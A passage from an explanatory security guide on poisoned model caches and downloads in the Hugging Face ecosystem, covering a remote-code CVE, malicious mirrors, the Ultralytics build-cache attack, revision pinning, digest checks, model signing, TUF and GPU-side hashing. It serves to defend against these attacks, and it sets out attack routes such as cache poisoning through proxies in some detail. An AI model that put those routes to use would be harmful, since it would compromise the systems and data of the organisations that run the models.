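| Repairing the mirror or proxy | Stops new bad downloads, but leaves both local copies |
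| Restarting the program or upgrading Transformers | Leaves both copies |
| Forcing a download | Replaces the hub cache copy if its ETag was genuine, but leaves the module cache copy |
| Deleting only the module cache | Transformers copies the file from the hub cache again |
| Deleting only Heron's folder in the hub cache | The client downloads a clean file, but Transformers runs the old copy |
| Deleting both after repairing the proxy | Removes the file |

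Deleting a single revision from the hub cache can also leave the bad file in place. According to Hugging Face, the deletion tool removes a blob only if no remaining revision uses it. If the bad `modeling_heron.py` belongs to two commits and the engineer deletes one of them, the blob stays. Deleting the repository's whole folder is safer and also removes any false "not found" markers.

The same applies in the module cache. Python may save a compiled version of a file beside the source, so the engineer should delete the whole Heron folder rather than replace one file. Programs that have already imported the code keep it in memory until they stop.

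None of this undoes what the code did when it ran. It could have copied passwords or changed another model's files in the same cache. If the harmful file ran outside a sandbox, the bank should treat the machine as compromised and replace its credentials.

### CVE-2026-80047: a file saved before consent

Some models come with their own text-generation code in `custom_generate/generate.py`. Because of a flaw in Transformers, refusing to run this code stopped it from running but left the file in the module cache on disk. The function that loads the file, `load_custom_generate()`, downloaded it and copied it to the cache before checking the trust setting.

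Prasanna Dabi reported the flaw, and CERT/CC notified Hugging Face on 4 August 2026. The first public notice, CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk prior to consent* (2026), followed on 1 September and listed versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 as affected. At that point there was no fix and no statement from Hugging Face.

That range was wrong at both ends. CERT/CC revised the notice on 24 September to list versions 4.57.0 to 5.16.1, with the fix in version 5.17.0, which Hugging Face had released on 9 September. In the revised notice, Hugging Face explains that the function didn't exist before version 4.52 and that it asked for consent first until version 4.57.0 reversed the order. Anyone who checked version 5.16.1 against the first notice would have wrongly concluded that it was safe.

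The flaw was easiest to trigger in versions 4.57.0 to 4.57.6, where loading a model from a repository with this file was enough. From version 5.0.0, the user also had to ask for the custom generation code.

#### How serious it was

OSV's *CVE-2026-80047* (2026) rates the flaw 7.8 out of 10 for severity, or "High", while Hugging Face rates it 4.3, or "Low". The higher score is based on a complete loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, which an attacker could cause by running code. Hugging Face objects that this contradicts the advisory's description, in which the code doesn't run without consent. Its lower score reflects only a limited effect on integrity, from the unwanted file. OSV still listed 7.8 after updating its entry on 28 October.

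Hugging Face is right about the score for the attack the notice describes, in which someone publishes a malicious repository and a user loads it. An unwanted file that doesn't run is much less serious than running code.

CERT/CC warned that where cache paths are reused, an attacker's file "may be served later during trusted model loads". Hugging Face replied that the path includes the repository's full 40-character commit hash, so two repositories, or two revisions of one repository, can't share a path. It added that it would welcome a demonstration if the reporter had one.

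The July 2026 code supports Hugging Face's description of the path. A file from a malicious repository wouldn't replace Heron's file, because it would be in a different folder. But this depends on the server correctly reporting which repository and commit a file belongs to. A malicious mirror can send its own file as part of Heron, with Heron's genuine commit hash, and the file will then have the same path as the genuine one.

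Suppose Heron has a genuine `generate.py`, and the bank's compromised proxy sends a changed version to an engineer with an affected version of Transformers. The engineer refuses to run it, but because of the flaw, Transformers has already saved it in the module cache under Heron's genuine commit. A week later, with the proxy repaired, the engineer reads the clean file on the hub and agrees to run it. Transformers finds the changed file in the cache and runs that instead.

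This route is close to what CERT/CC feared, although its notices don't describe it or report any attack that used the flaw. The route needs a compromised server, an affected version and a user who changes their mind, so it doesn't justify a score of 7.8. But because it exists, Hugging Face's reply answers the concern only for downloads from the real hub.

Upgrading to 5.17.0 stops new files from arriving this way but doesn't remove old ones. For people who can't upgrade immediately, Hugging Face recommends clearing the module cache and says the hub cache doesn't need clearing. This removes the unwanted copy from the module cache. But the function downloads the file to the hub cache first, so a copy remains there, and Transformers would use it if the user later gave consent. After a suspected interception, the bank should clear both caches.

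### Whether an attacker with access to a cache has already won

On a private laptop, poisoning a cache usually gives an attacker little they don't already have. The caches are in the engineer's home folder, and someone who can change files there can usually also edit the engineer's scripts or the commands that run at login. They would have little reason to bother with Heron.

An attacker-in-the-middle is different because they never had permission to write to the laptop; the engineer's own client saved the file. But the harmful code ran with the engineer's permissions on Monday, and could have installed itself somewhere more useful to the attacker than a model cache. The cache matters more if the first run was confined or never happened. For example, if the bank downloads models in one job and loads them in another, the download job never runs the code. The changed file stays in the cache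 until a job with access to customer data imports it.

A sandbox can have the same weakness. Suppose the engineer tries an unknown model in a container, but gives the container write access to the normal hub cache to avoid downloading everything again. The unknown model's code can't reach the engineer's passwords, but it can change Heron's files in the cache. The changed code then runs outside the sandbox when the engineer first loads Heron there, or next loads it there after clearing the module cache.

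The objection fails completely when the person who writes to the cache and the person who loads from it have different permissions.

| Place | Who can put a bad file there | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Private laptop | The user, or any program they run | The same user |
| Shared cluster folder | Anyone in the group, if the group can write to it | Everyone who loads the model |
| Container image | Whoever builds the image, or an interceptor during the build | Every container that starts from the image |
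| Build system's cache | Any job that can save to it | Later jobs, including ones that publish software |

#### Shared cluster folders

Research groups and companies often share a hub cache to save space. Fifty people who each kept their own copy of a 100-gigabyte model would need 5 terabytes, but a shared cache needs only one copy.

If everyone in the group can write to that folder, someone who steals one person's password can change `modeling_heron.py` for all 50. Each colleague then runs the changed code with their own permissions. The client gives each new file the folder's usual permissions, so files are open to the whole group if the administrators set the folder up that way.

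Because each user has a private module cache, people who loaded this commit of Heron before the change keep running their clean copies. Those who first load it while the shared file is altered get the harmful copy, and they keep running it after the administrators restore the file. Checking the shared folder wouldn't reveal which users have it.

Before the June 2026 change *Require `trust_remote_code` to run a local-directory `custom_generate`*, a colleague could also edit custom generation code in a shared model folder, and it would run even for users who had left `trust_remote_code` off.

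#### Container images

A company may build a container image with Heron already cached in it. If the download was bad, every container started from that image has the bad file. Deleting the file from a running container doesn't remove it from the image, so new containers will still have it.

Rebuilding the image may not help either. Build tools save the result of each step and reuse it if the instructions haven't changed. The instruction to download Heron hasn't changed, so the tool may skip the download and put the old files into the new image. The company has to rebuild without reusing the saved results and then replace the running containers.

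A clean image is harder to poison later than a shared folder, because the image doesn't change after the build. Once the company knows that an image is bad, it can also find every container that uses it.

#### Ultralytics and the build cache

Build systems also cache files between jobs, mainly to avoid downloading the same packages again. In December 2024, attackers used such a cache to put malicious code into `ultralytics`, a popular Python package for running YOLO image-recognition models.

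The project built its releases with GitHub Actions, a service that runs jobs automatically when something happens in a repository. One job, which ran when an outsider proposed a change, handled the name of the outsider's branch unsafely, and this let the attackers run commands inside the job. They used those commands to poison a cache that the release job later restored. The release job then built their code into versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 and published them. People who installed these versions got a hidden cryptocurrency miner.

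The project's public source code stayed clean, as the lab's repository does in the Heron example. The attackers poisoned a software package, not a downloaded model, so the case isn't evidence of how often attackers poison model caches. But it answers the objection well. Write access to the cache was useful because the release job could publish to users and the outsider's job wasn't supposed to.

Two more malicious versions, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, were released a few days later, apparently with a stolen publishing token, so clearing the cache wouldn't have stopped them.

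### Protecting and rebuilding caches

**Read-only caches.** On a cluster, one account can download models to the shared hub cache while everyone else can only read it. A stolen user password is then not enough to change Heron for other people. This works best if users ask for a full commit hash or work in offline mode, because the client can then use a cached file without writing anything. If they ask for "main" and the lab has published a new commit, the client will try to update the cache and fail.

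Read-only permissions don't protect against a file that was already bad when it entered the cache. The account that fills the cache should download models but never load them, because a model's custom code could use that account's write access to change all the other models.

**Separate caches.** Each user can have their own hub cache, though this uses more disk space. Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)* describes the `--cache-dir` option, which sets the folder for a single download, and the `HF_HUB_CACHE` setting sets it for every download. In a build system, jobs that outsiders can trigger should likewise have no access to any cache that a release job uses.

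A sensible compromise is to share a read-only hub cache and give each user a private module cache. The weights take up nearly all the space, so private copies of the Python files add very little. Each job can even start with an empty module cache and delete it at the end, so that no copy outlasts the job.

Administrators who want this arrangement should set `HF_HUB_CACHE` to the shared folder and leave `HF_HOME` alone. `HF_HOME` moves the whole Hugging Face folder, which by default also contains the module cache and users' saved access tokens.

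**Rebuilding from verified files.** After an incident, the bank should first repair the proxy or stop using it, and stop every program that has loaded Heron. Starting with new, empty caches is easier than hunting for bad files in the old ones, which investigators may want to examine. The bank can download Heron again by a route it trusts and check the files against digests from a separate source, using a tool such as `hf cache verify`. It should make the new hub cache read-only, build new container images from it and let jobs load the model only after the files pass this check.

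## Pinning a revision and comparing digests

When the bank downloads Heron again, the engineer has to choose a version and make sure that the right files arrive. Pinning sets the version by requesting one fixed commit instead of the newest one. Only comparing digests can show that the files belong to that commit. The two steps are easy to confuse because a commit hash is itself a digest that depends on every file in the repository. However, the Hugging Face client puts that hash in its request but never checks the files against it.

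### What pinning prevents

To pin Heron, the engineer gives the full 40-digit commit hash as the `revision` when loading the model. If someone later steals the lab's account and adds a harmful commit to "main", the bank's scripts will keep requesting the old commit. Pinning would also have prevented the race condition in Diffusers, because the library would have requested the same commit both times.

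A tag doesn't give this protection, since anyone who controls the lab's account can move it. Hinds and Kammel's *Silent Injection* surveyed how open-source projects load models and classed tags such as `v1.0.0` as unsafe, along with `main`.

Pinning also keeps out good changes. If the lab fixes a security flaw in `modeling_heron.py`, the bank won't get the fix until someone reviews the new commit and changes the hash. That review is usually short, because the engineer only has to read the changed lines. The pinned request would also fail if the lab deleted the repository or rewrote its history, so the bank should keep its own copy.

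It is also safer for the engineer to copy the hash from the history of "main" on the hub's own website than from an online tutorial. People without write access to a repository can propose changes through a pull request, and Hugging Face keeps these proposals in the same repository under names such as `refs/pr/5`. Their commits have hashes like any others, so an engineer who copied one from a tutorial could pin code that appears under the lab's name but that an outsider proposed and the lab never accepted.

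### Separate pins for code and weights

One `revision` doesn't always cover everything a program loads. In Hinds and Kammel's example of safe code, the model, the tokenizer and a dataset each have their own hash. An engineer who pinned only the model would still get the newest tokenizer, and a changed tokenizer can do harm without any custom code.

The weights and the Python code can also be in different repositories. Suppose a second company fine-tunes Heron on financial documents and publishes the result as Heron-Finance. Its configuration may point back to the lab's repository for `modeling_heron.py`. If the engineer pins Heron-Finance with `revision`, that pins only the commit in the second company's repository. Transformers will still fetch the Python file from the lab's "main" branch unless the engineer also sets `code_revision`. If the code and weights are in the same repository, `revision`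 covers both.

This mistake is easy to make and leaves the more dangerous file unpinned. The engineer can check the `auto_map` entry in the configuration, where another repository's name and two hyphens come before the class name.

### Why a pinned download can still contain changed files

Suppose the engineer pins Heron correctly, but `HF_ENDPOINT` points to a malicious mirror. The client requests `modeling_heron.py` at the pinned commit, and the mirror returns a changed file with the same commit hash in its headers. The client stores the file under that commit, Transformers runs it, and the bank's logs wrongly record that the machine loaded the approved version.

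Hinds and Kammel write that pinning provides "cryptographic assurance against model substitution attacks". They mainly discuss attacks in which someone takes over the publisher's account, and pinning works well against these as long as the hub returns the right commit. It gives no such assurance against a mirror, because the client doesn't compute anything it could compare with the commit hash.

Pinning reduces how often the bank depends on the mirror, because when a script pins a full commit hash, the client reuses the cached file without contacting any server. An attacker who takes over the mirror later can't change a clean copy already in the cache. But if the changed file arrives in the first download, pinning keeps it in use longer, because a pinned script never requests a newer commit.

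Python's package installer, pip, can both pin a package's version and check its digest. A company can pin version 2.4.0 of `hf`, Hugging Face's command-line tool, by writing that number in its list of requirements. It can also add the package's SHA-256 digest, which appears on the Python Package Index page for Hugging Face's *hf 2.4.0* (2026). Pip then rejects any file with a different digest. Transformers lets the user name a revision but has no similar option for the digests of a model's files.

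### How to compute the digests

Hugging Face uses one formula for files that Git stores directly, such as `modeling_heron.py`, and another for large files, such as the weights:

Git file digest = SHA-1("blob" + space + length + zero byte + content)

Large file digest = SHA-256(content)

The length is the number of bytes in the content, written as a decimal number. The zero byte separates this header from the content.

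A file that contains only the text `Hello, World!`, with no line break at the end, has 13 bytes. Git therefore computes the SHA-1 of `blob 13`, a zero byte and the text, 21 bytes in all. Hugging Face gives this digest in its source code as an example. The table compares it with the digests from similar calculations.

| Content | Calculation | Digest |
|---|---|---|
| `Hello, World!` | Git file digest | `b45ef6fec89518d314f546fd6c3025367b721684` |
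| `Hello, World!` | SHA-1 without Git's header | `0a0a9f2a6772942557ab5355d76af442f8f65e01` |
| `Hello, World!` and a line break | Git file digest | `8ab686eafeb1f44702738c8b0f24f2567c36da6d` |
| `Hello, World!` | SHA-256 of the content | `dffd6021bb2bd5b0af676290809ec3a53191dd81c7f70a4b28688a362182986f` |

An engineer who runs an ordinary SHA-1 tool on a clean `modeling_heron.py` will therefore get a different value from the one on the hub, and may wrongly suspect tampering. A text editor that adds a line break or switches to Windows line endings will also change the digest.

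Two SHA-256 digests of the same file can differ because Git's newer SHA-256 format still includes the header in the hash, while Hugging Face hashes large files without it. For an empty file, the digest with the header begins `473a0f4c`, according to Debian's *hash-info*, a file from Git's test suite. Without the header, it begins `e3b0c442`.

### Git clones and container images

Git connects each file to the commit through a chain of digests. A list called a tree holds the names and digests of the files in a folder. In an example from GitHub, one entry links `file.rb` to a 40-digit hash. The commit contains the digest of the top-level tree, along with the author, date, message and hashes of any earlier commits it builds on. Git computes the commit hash from all of this.

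If a mirror changed one letter of `modeling_heron.py`, the file's digest would change. The tree would then have a different digest, and so would the commit.

When the engineer clones a repository, Git computes the hash of every file, tree and commit it receives. The engineer can then ask for the pinned commit, and Git will find it only if the mirror sent the lab's genuine files. If the engineer clones "main" and uses whatever arrives without naming a commit, this check is lost, because the mirror can supply its own commit with hashes that all match.

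The commit also covers the weights, because it includes pointer files that contain the weights' SHA-256 digests. Git LFS, the extension that downloads large files, checks each file against the digest in its pointer.

The Hugging Face client downloads only the files, not the tree and the commit, so it couldn't connect `modeling_heron.py` to the commit hash even if it computed the file's digest. For a typical model repository, those two objects total a few kilobytes, so a client could easily download them and make the check.

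Registries for container images also let users request a fixed version. An image has a manifest that lists the digests of its parts. A user can request the image by a tag, which the publisher can move to another image, or by the SHA-256 digest of the manifest. If the user gives a digest, the container software checks the manifest against it and then checks each part against the manifest. A malicious mirror can therefore withhold the image but can't substitute another one.

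| Method | What the software checks | Could a dishonest mirror change `modeling_heron.py`? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face client, "main" | The file's length | Yes |
| Hugging Face client, full commit hash | The file's length | Yes |
| Git clone of "main" | Every object against its hash | Yes, by supplying its own commit |
| Git clone, then the full commit hash | Every object, up to the requested commit | Only with a SHA-1 collision |
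| Container image by tag | The image's parts against the mirror's manifest | Yes, by supplying its own manifest |
| Container image by digest | The manifest against the requested digest, then the parts | No |

The bank could build Heron into a container image and request that image by digest. Its servers would then run exactly the files in the image, but the bank would still have to check those files when it built the image.

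### SHA-1 collisions

In 2017, researchers at Google and the Dutch research institute CWI published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 digest. Other researchers later spent tens of thousands of dollars on computing to produce collisions between files whose beginnings they could choose separately. SHA-1 is therefore unsafe when an attacker can prepare both files.

As with Dragonfly's MD5 digests, this could help a dishonest publisher, but it doesn't let a mirror's operator replace an honest lab's file. Nobody has publicly shown how to make a harmful file that matches the SHA-1 digest of an existing one.

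An outsider could try to persuade an honest lab to accept a specially prepared file. But known methods leave a block of random-looking bytes in both files, which would be hard to hide in a short Python file.

The two 2017 PDF files with the same SHA-1 digest have different Git digests, because Git adds a header before computing the SHA-1. An attacker can account for that header when computing a collision, so Git relies on a version of SHA-1 that recognizes the known collision methods and rejects files made with them.

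Hugging Face's Python client doesn't have that defence. Its hashing functions come from a module named `insecure_hashlib`, which uses Python's ordinary SHA-1. A digest comparison in this client is therefore weaker for the Python files, which run on the machine, than for large weights files, which get SHA-256. The engineer can fix this by also recording a SHA-256 digest of each Python file during the code review.

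### What `hf cache verify` compares

Hugging Face introduced the `hf cache verify` command in November 2025 as a way to make sure that a cache "is not corrupted and is in sync with the remote repository". The command can also detect tampering if the digests come from a server the attacker doesn't control.

The command finds the local folder for one revision, either in the hub cache or wherever the user put the files. It fetches the list of files in that revision and their digests from the hub. It then computes the digest of each local file on the list, using Git's formula for ordinary files and SHA-256 for large ones. If any digest differs from the hub's, the command prints the expected and actual values and exits with an error, so a script can stop before loading the model.

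#### Where the digests come from

The command gets its reference digests from the configured endpoint, so a mirror can supply both the file and the digest. Hugging Face's code from October 2025 creates the client for this command with the user's token but no separate address. The same client's other requests use the endpoint in its settings, as the code for liking a repository shows, and nothing in the command switches back to huggingface.co. If `HF_ENDPOINT` points to a malicious mirror, the engineer should expect a changed `modeling_heron.py` to pass the check.

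The engineer can first run `hf env`, which prints the endpoint in use. They should run it in the same environment as the check, because a scheduled job can have different settings from the engineer's terminal. Even if the endpoint is huggingface.co, a company proxy that decrypts traffic could change the list of digests on its way to the bank, so the check is more useful on a machine outside that proxy.

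#### Extra files, missing files and the module cache

By default, the command warns about files that are missing locally or don't exist on the hub, but it doesn't fail. When hanouticelina (2025) proposed the command, another Hugging Face developer, Wauplin, argued that missing files shouldn't make it fail because people often download only part of a repository. This default suits everyday use, but it can hide tampering.

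Suppose the bank's proxy added a file called `custom_generate/generate.py`, which Heron's genuine repository doesn't have. Even with digests from the real hub, the command would have no digest for this file. It would warn that one local file didn't exist on the hub, then report that all the checksums matched. The `--fail-on-extra-files` option turns the warning into an error. If the bank has downloaded the whole repository, it should also use `--fail-on-missing-files`, which would reveal that a mirror had hidden the safetensors weights.

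The command checks one folder at a time, by default in the hub cache, so the engineer still has to clear the module cache separately.

The engineer should also name the revision. If they check a separate folder without naming it, the command compares the folder with the current "main", and an untampered copy of an older version fails the check if the lab has since changed any of the files.

The bank has to run this command itself, after downloading the files and before loading them. `hf download` is suitable for the download because it saves the files without importing their code.

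### Getting digests by an independent route

A digest is useful against an attacker only if the attacker couldn't change both the digest and the file. The bank can meet this condition in several ways, each with its own limits.

The easiest way for most models is to use Git over a different connection. The engineer can clone Heron directly from huggingface.co on a machine that doesn't use the bank's proxy, with large-file downloads turned off. This takes little time because the clone contains the Python files and the pointers but not the weights. After checking out the pinned commit, the engineer can read the lab's code and the SHA-256 digest of each weights file. The bank can still download the weights from a faster mirror and check them against those digests.

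The lab could also publish digests on its own website or in a paper. This would help even if an attacker had broken into the hub, as long as they couldn't also edit the website or paper.

A list of digests stored beside the files is much less useful. For example, *verify download*, part of Meta's software for running Llama models, reads a file called `checklist.chk` from the model's own folder and checks the files against the MD5 digests in it. This will find a damaged download, but someone who can replace the whole folder can replace the checklist too.

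The bank can also make its own list. After reviewing Heron, the engineer can record the SHA-256 digest of every file and keep the list somewhere model servers can't write to. Each server can then check its files against it before loading them, without contacting the hub.

| Source of the digests | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The same mirror as the files | Accidental damage | Any change by the mirror's operator |
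| The hub, over a separate connection | Changes by a mirror or proxy | A harmful commit from a stolen account, or a compromised hub |
| The lab's own website or paper | Changes at the hub, mirror or proxy | An attacker who also controls the website, or a dishonest lab |
| The bank's record from its review | Any later change | A file that was already bad, if the reviewer missed it |

If the lab signed its list of digests, the engineer could safely get the list from any server, as long as they knew the lab's public key.

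Whichever source the bank uses, its tool has to check the Python files as well as the weights, and some tools check only large files. According to its file *cache.rs*, one Hugging Face client for the Rust programming language compares cached files with the SHA-256 digests in the hub's large-file records. A small file like `modeling_heron.py` normally has no such record, so a successful check may cover hundreds of gigabytes of weights but none of the code.

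### How rarely people pin

Hinds and Kammel started with the top 50,000 open-source repositories on GitHub and found 1,668 that used Hugging Face's libraries. Their program searched the source code for downloads that didn't name a fixed commit. It rated 1,618 repositories (97%) as unsafe, 48 as partially safe and 2 as safe. The survey's headline figure of 99% evidently includes the partially safe group.

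These numbers probably overstate how many developers have made a mistake. Many open-source projects let the user choose a model when the program runs, so the developer has no particular commit to pin. Code can also read the revision from a settings file, which a scanner may miss. The numbers also include tests and tutorials, which few people use to handle anything valuable.

The survey also doesn't show how many of these programs turn on the trust setting and could therefore run new custom code. Companies may pin revisions more carefully in private systems than in public code.

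Even with these problems, the survey shows that pinning is uncommon in popular public code. If half of the unsafe ratings were wrong, 809 repositories would still be rated unsafe, nearly half of those surveyed.

Siddiq and colleagues found the same habit in code that ships with models. On Hugging Face, Bandit gave 3,803 warnings about unsafe downloads from the hub, in Python files that could run while a model was loading. The paper reports that these warnings made up 4.00% of all Bandit's findings there. The share of repositories affected may differ, since one repository can produce many warnings. It can't be above 7.7% of the repositories with custom code, because Bandit raised no alerts in the rest.

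The two studies aren't fully independent. Hinds and Kammel wrote a Bandit check for unpinned downloads, and the warnings in Siddiq and colleagues' study probably come from it. A mistake in how the check recognizes pinned downloads could affect both sets of results.

The warnings in the models' own code also show that pinning a model doesn't pin everything its code downloads. Suppose `modeling_heron.py` downloads a second model when it runs, and the lab didn't pin that download. The bank can pin Heron and check every file in its repository, but the second model will still come from the newest version of another repository. The engineer should look for such downloads when reviewing the Python code. Running Heron without network access, with any extra files downloaded and checked beforehand, would block any downloads the engineer missed.

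## Signatures and protected update metadata

Each time the lab releases a new version of Heron, the bank's engineer has to get new digests by a route that an attacker doesn't control. If the lab signs its digests, the engineer needs such a route only to learn who signs for the lab. The digests can then travel with the files through any mirror or proxy, because an attacker who changes the digests can't produce the lab's signature for the altered ones.

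### How a lab signs a model

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard format for signing models, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature that covers all of a model's files and is stored in a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model's files. The lab can sign with its own private key, with a certificate from a company's certificate authority, or through Sigstore, a public service that ties signatures to login accounts. The signing tool uses Sigstore by default.

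Red Hat's *Model Transparency*, the guide to one version of the tool, describes most of the process. For Heron it would go like this:

1. The tool computes the SHA-256 digest of each file in Heron's folder and makes a list of file names and digests.
2. Someone at the lab logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account, and the tool receives a short-lived token that identifies the account.
3. The tool creates a new pair of keys for this one signature. Sigstore checks the token and issues a short-lived certificate that ties the public key to the account, for example `release@lab.example`.
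4. The tool signs the list with the private key, which nobody needs again.
5. Sigstore records the signature in a public log that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. The tool saves the list, signature, certificate and proof of the log entry in one file, such as `model.sig`.

The certificate soon expires, but the log shows that the lab signed while the certificate was valid, so the bank can still check the signature a year later. The lab also has no long-lived key to steal, although its login account becomes just as valuable to an attacker.

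### How the bank checks it

The engineer gives the tool the model folder, the signature file, the account that should have signed and that account's login provider. The tool checks the signature, certificate and log entry, and confirms that the certificate names the expected account. It then computes the digests of the files on the bank's disk and compares them with the signed list. If a proxy has changed even one letter of `modeling_heron.py`, the file's digest won't match the signed one and the check fails.

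The lab can sign a model with default settings, but the engineer has to specify whose signature to accept when verifying it. Sigstore's *model_signing* documentation says there are "no sensible defaults" for verification, because anyone with a suitable account, including an attacker, can get a valid Sigstore signature.

The public log makes misuse of the lab's account visible but doesn't prevent it. The bank's tool accepts a Sigstore signature only with proof that the signature is in the log, so an attacker who signs a false Heron as the lab has to leave a public record. Red Hat advises signers to watch the log for signatures they didn't make. If the lab doesn't watch it, the record helps only after someone becomes suspicious for another reason. A lab that signs with its own private key gets no such record.

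Signature-checking tools can have flaws too. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, version 1.0.1 fixed a bug in which the command-line tool reported success even after a signature had failed verification. A script that relied on that result would have loaded a changed model. A team can test for this kind of failure by altering one byte in a copy of a signed model and checking that its script stops.

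### Which files a signature covers

By default, the signature covers every file in the model's folder, including Python and configuration files, except `.git/`, `.github/`, `.gitattributes` and `.gitignore`, according to the source code for this step, Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*. The lab can leave out other files when it signs, such as a README it expects to edit. Since version 1.1.0, the signature has recorded these exceptions, and the tool can skip the same files during the check. Leaving out a README is harmless, but if the lab left out a folder of Python files, an attacker could change that code without the check detecting it.

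| Change to Heron after the lab signed it | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| An edited Python file, configuration, tokenizer or weights file | Fails |
| A missing weights file | Fails |
| An added `custom_generate/generate.py` | Fails, unless the user has chosen to ignore unsigned files |
| An edit to a file that the lab left out | Can pass |
| An edit to code in a different repository | Passes |

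The check is stricter about added files than `hf cache verify`, which only warns about them by default. But version 1.1.0 also introduced an option, `--ignore_unsigned_files`, that accepts files that aren't on the signed list. With this option the bank could keep its own notes in the model folder, but an attacker could also add a Python file without making the check fail. The bank would do better to keep its notes elsewhere.

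The last row of the table matters for models like Heron-Finance, whose configuration points to Python code in the lab's repository. The tool reads only the files in the model's folder, so the second company's signature covers the pointer but not the code. The engineer needs to check a signature or digest for each repository.

A legitimate addition can also make the check fail. Publishers may want to add evidence about a model later, such as a record of how they built it, without signing everything again. Bean (2025), in *Add configurable exclusion of attestation files from model signatures*, proposed leaving such files out of the signature by default. In April 2026 the developers put the proposal on hold until they had agreed on a general rule for exceptions.

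The engineer may also get an error from an intact copy in the hub cache, because the `snapshots` folder normally contains links, which the tool rejects unless the user allows them. The engineer can avoid this by downloading Heron to a separate folder or turning on the option to allow links. Either way, the tool checks only the folder the engineer names, so it wouldn't find a changed file in the module cache.

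### Old versions with valid signatures

A signature shows who vouched for the files but not whether a newer version exists. The lab's March signature on Heron stays valid after the June security fix, so the signature doesn't stop a rollback or freeze attack.

The Update Framework (TUF) is a design for protecting software updates with signed metadata, which is information about the files and their versions. TUF's *Roles and metadata* lists four required roles, each with its own metadata file. Each role also has its own keys, and its metadata is valid only if a minimum number of those keys, called the threshold, have signed it. If a role has five keys and a threshold of three, someone who steals two of them can't produce valid metadata for that role.

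| Role | What it signs | What a mirror's operator could do with enough of this role's keys |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Each role's keys and threshold | Replace the other roles' keys and take over the whole system |
| Targets | The list of files and their digests | Sign a list of harmful files, which clients reject if the snapshot gives the real list's digest |
| Snapshot | Which lists belong together | Combine old and new lists, which clients reject if the timestamp gives the real snapshot's digest |
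| Timestamp | Which snapshot is newest | Hide new versions until the old snapshot expires |

Every TUF metadata file has a version number and an expiry date. Suppose a hub uses TUF for Heron, with timestamps that expire after one day. In July, a malicious mirror offers the March version to two people at the bank.

The engineer's client stored the version numbers from the June metadata, so it rejects the lower ones from March and the rollback fails. The new employee's client has no earlier version numbers to compare, but it also stops because the March timestamp expired months ago.

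Expiry dates also limit how long a freeze can last. The mirror could have hidden the June fix for up to a day by resending the last timestamp it had. After that, the engineer's client would have stopped with an error, as an early client specification for The Update Framework (TUF) requires when metadata has expired. TUF can't make a mirror deliver the fix, but it makes the delay obvious. The Hugging Face client, by contrast, may use its cached copy without warning when it can't reach the hub.

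The snapshot also prevents a mirror from combining lists from different releases. If the weights and the Python code had separate lists, the snapshot would stop a mirror from offering the new weights with the old, flawed code. A signature on Heron's whole folder already prevents this within one model.

#### Replacing keys

TUF also needs a safe way to replace keys, since they can be lost or stolen. FINOS's *Tool release metadata*, a specification built on TUF, gives the rule for the root role. A client that trusts root version 5 asks for version 6 and accepts it only if it is signed with enough of the old keys and enough of the new keys. The client then does the same for version 7 and each later version in turn. This lets a machine that has been off for a year catch up without accepting a set of keys that the previous holders never approved.

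The first root file still has to reach the client by a trusted route, for example inside the client software. Software bugs can also defeat the design's protections. releasealert.dev lists a flaw in the Python version of TUF, fixed in version 0.12, that made clients trust a saved root file after it had failed its check. A library for the Rust programming language didn't check signature thresholds properly before version 0.7.1, so an attacker could meet a threshold with copies of one signature.

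#### Who would run it

TUF requires someone to sign a new timestamp every day, even if no model has changed, so the signing key normally has to be on a server connected to the internet. This is a lot to ask of a small lab that releases two models a year, but a hub could do it for all its publishers.

Sigstore uses TUF to distribute the keys for its own services. This protects the bank's tool from false or outdated Sigstore keys, but doesn't show whether the bank has the newest version of Heron.

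A rollback is a smaller problem for a bank that pins Heron and checks its digests, because the engineer has chosen the version and will notice if another one arrives. The bank could still miss the June fix, but it can remove much of that risk by following the lab's security announcements through a channel that doesn't depend on the mirror.

### Checking weights on the graphics processor

A signature check at download doesn't detect later changes to the files on disk, so the safest time to check is just before each load. Checking can be slow for large models. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) found that hashing GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, took up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor, depending on the hash function. Some computers can also move weights straight from storage to the graphics processor (GPU), bypassing the ordinary processor that would normally hash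 them.

Sentry therefore computes the digests on the GPU, once the weights are in GPU memory. Gan and Ghodsi assume an attacker who can change a model in transit, in the user's storage or on a compromised hub. They also assume that the machine doing the check is secure and that the system for distributing public keys works.

An ordinary hash function has to read a file in order, because each step uses the result of the one before. This wastes a GPU, which is fast because it does thousands of calculations at once. Sentry instead divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes the blocks separately and combines the results in pairs until one digest remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree. For four blocks, the calculation is:

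Digest = h(h(h(b₁), h(b₂)), h(h(b₃), h(b₄)))

Here h is the hash function and b₁ to b₄ are the blocks. Changing any block changes the final digest.

Datasets need a different method, because training programs usually shuffle the examples. Sentry hashes each example and adds the results:

Digest = h(x₁) + h(x₂) + … + h(xₙ) mod q

Sentry treats each hash as a row of 16-bit numbers and adds the hashes position by position, modulo 2¹⁶. The order of addition doesn't affect the sum, so Sentry can add each batch as it arrives and compare the total with the signed digest at the end.

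#### How much faster it is

Gan and Ghodsi report speedups of up to 269 times for models, measured on GPT2-XL with the SHA-3 hash function, and up to 180 times for datasets. The speedups were smaller with SHA-256, the default for OpenSSF Model Signing, because modern processors have special instructions for it. Sentry was then between 1.1 and 30 times faster on the main test card, and about 52 times faster for GPT2-XL on the A100, a data-centre GPU.

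The dataset figure covers the time-critical part of the check. The whole process of loading, checking and preparing data became up to 27 times faster for images and 10 times faster for text.

The comparison for models also measures Sentry against a processor that hashes the data in sequence. Sigstore's tool can hash pieces of a large file in parallel, or use BLAKE3, a hash function designed for parallel work. A bank that already used one of these options would probably see a smaller gain from Sentry than the headline figure.

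#### Too late for custom code

Sentry checks the weights after they reach the GPU, but Transformers imports `modeling_heron.py` before it loads them. If a proxy has added harmful code to that file, the code runs before Sentry starts. It could also disable the check, since both would normally run in the same program. Sentry's threat model assumes a secure machine, but an attacker-in-the-middle who can change custom code breaks that assumption.

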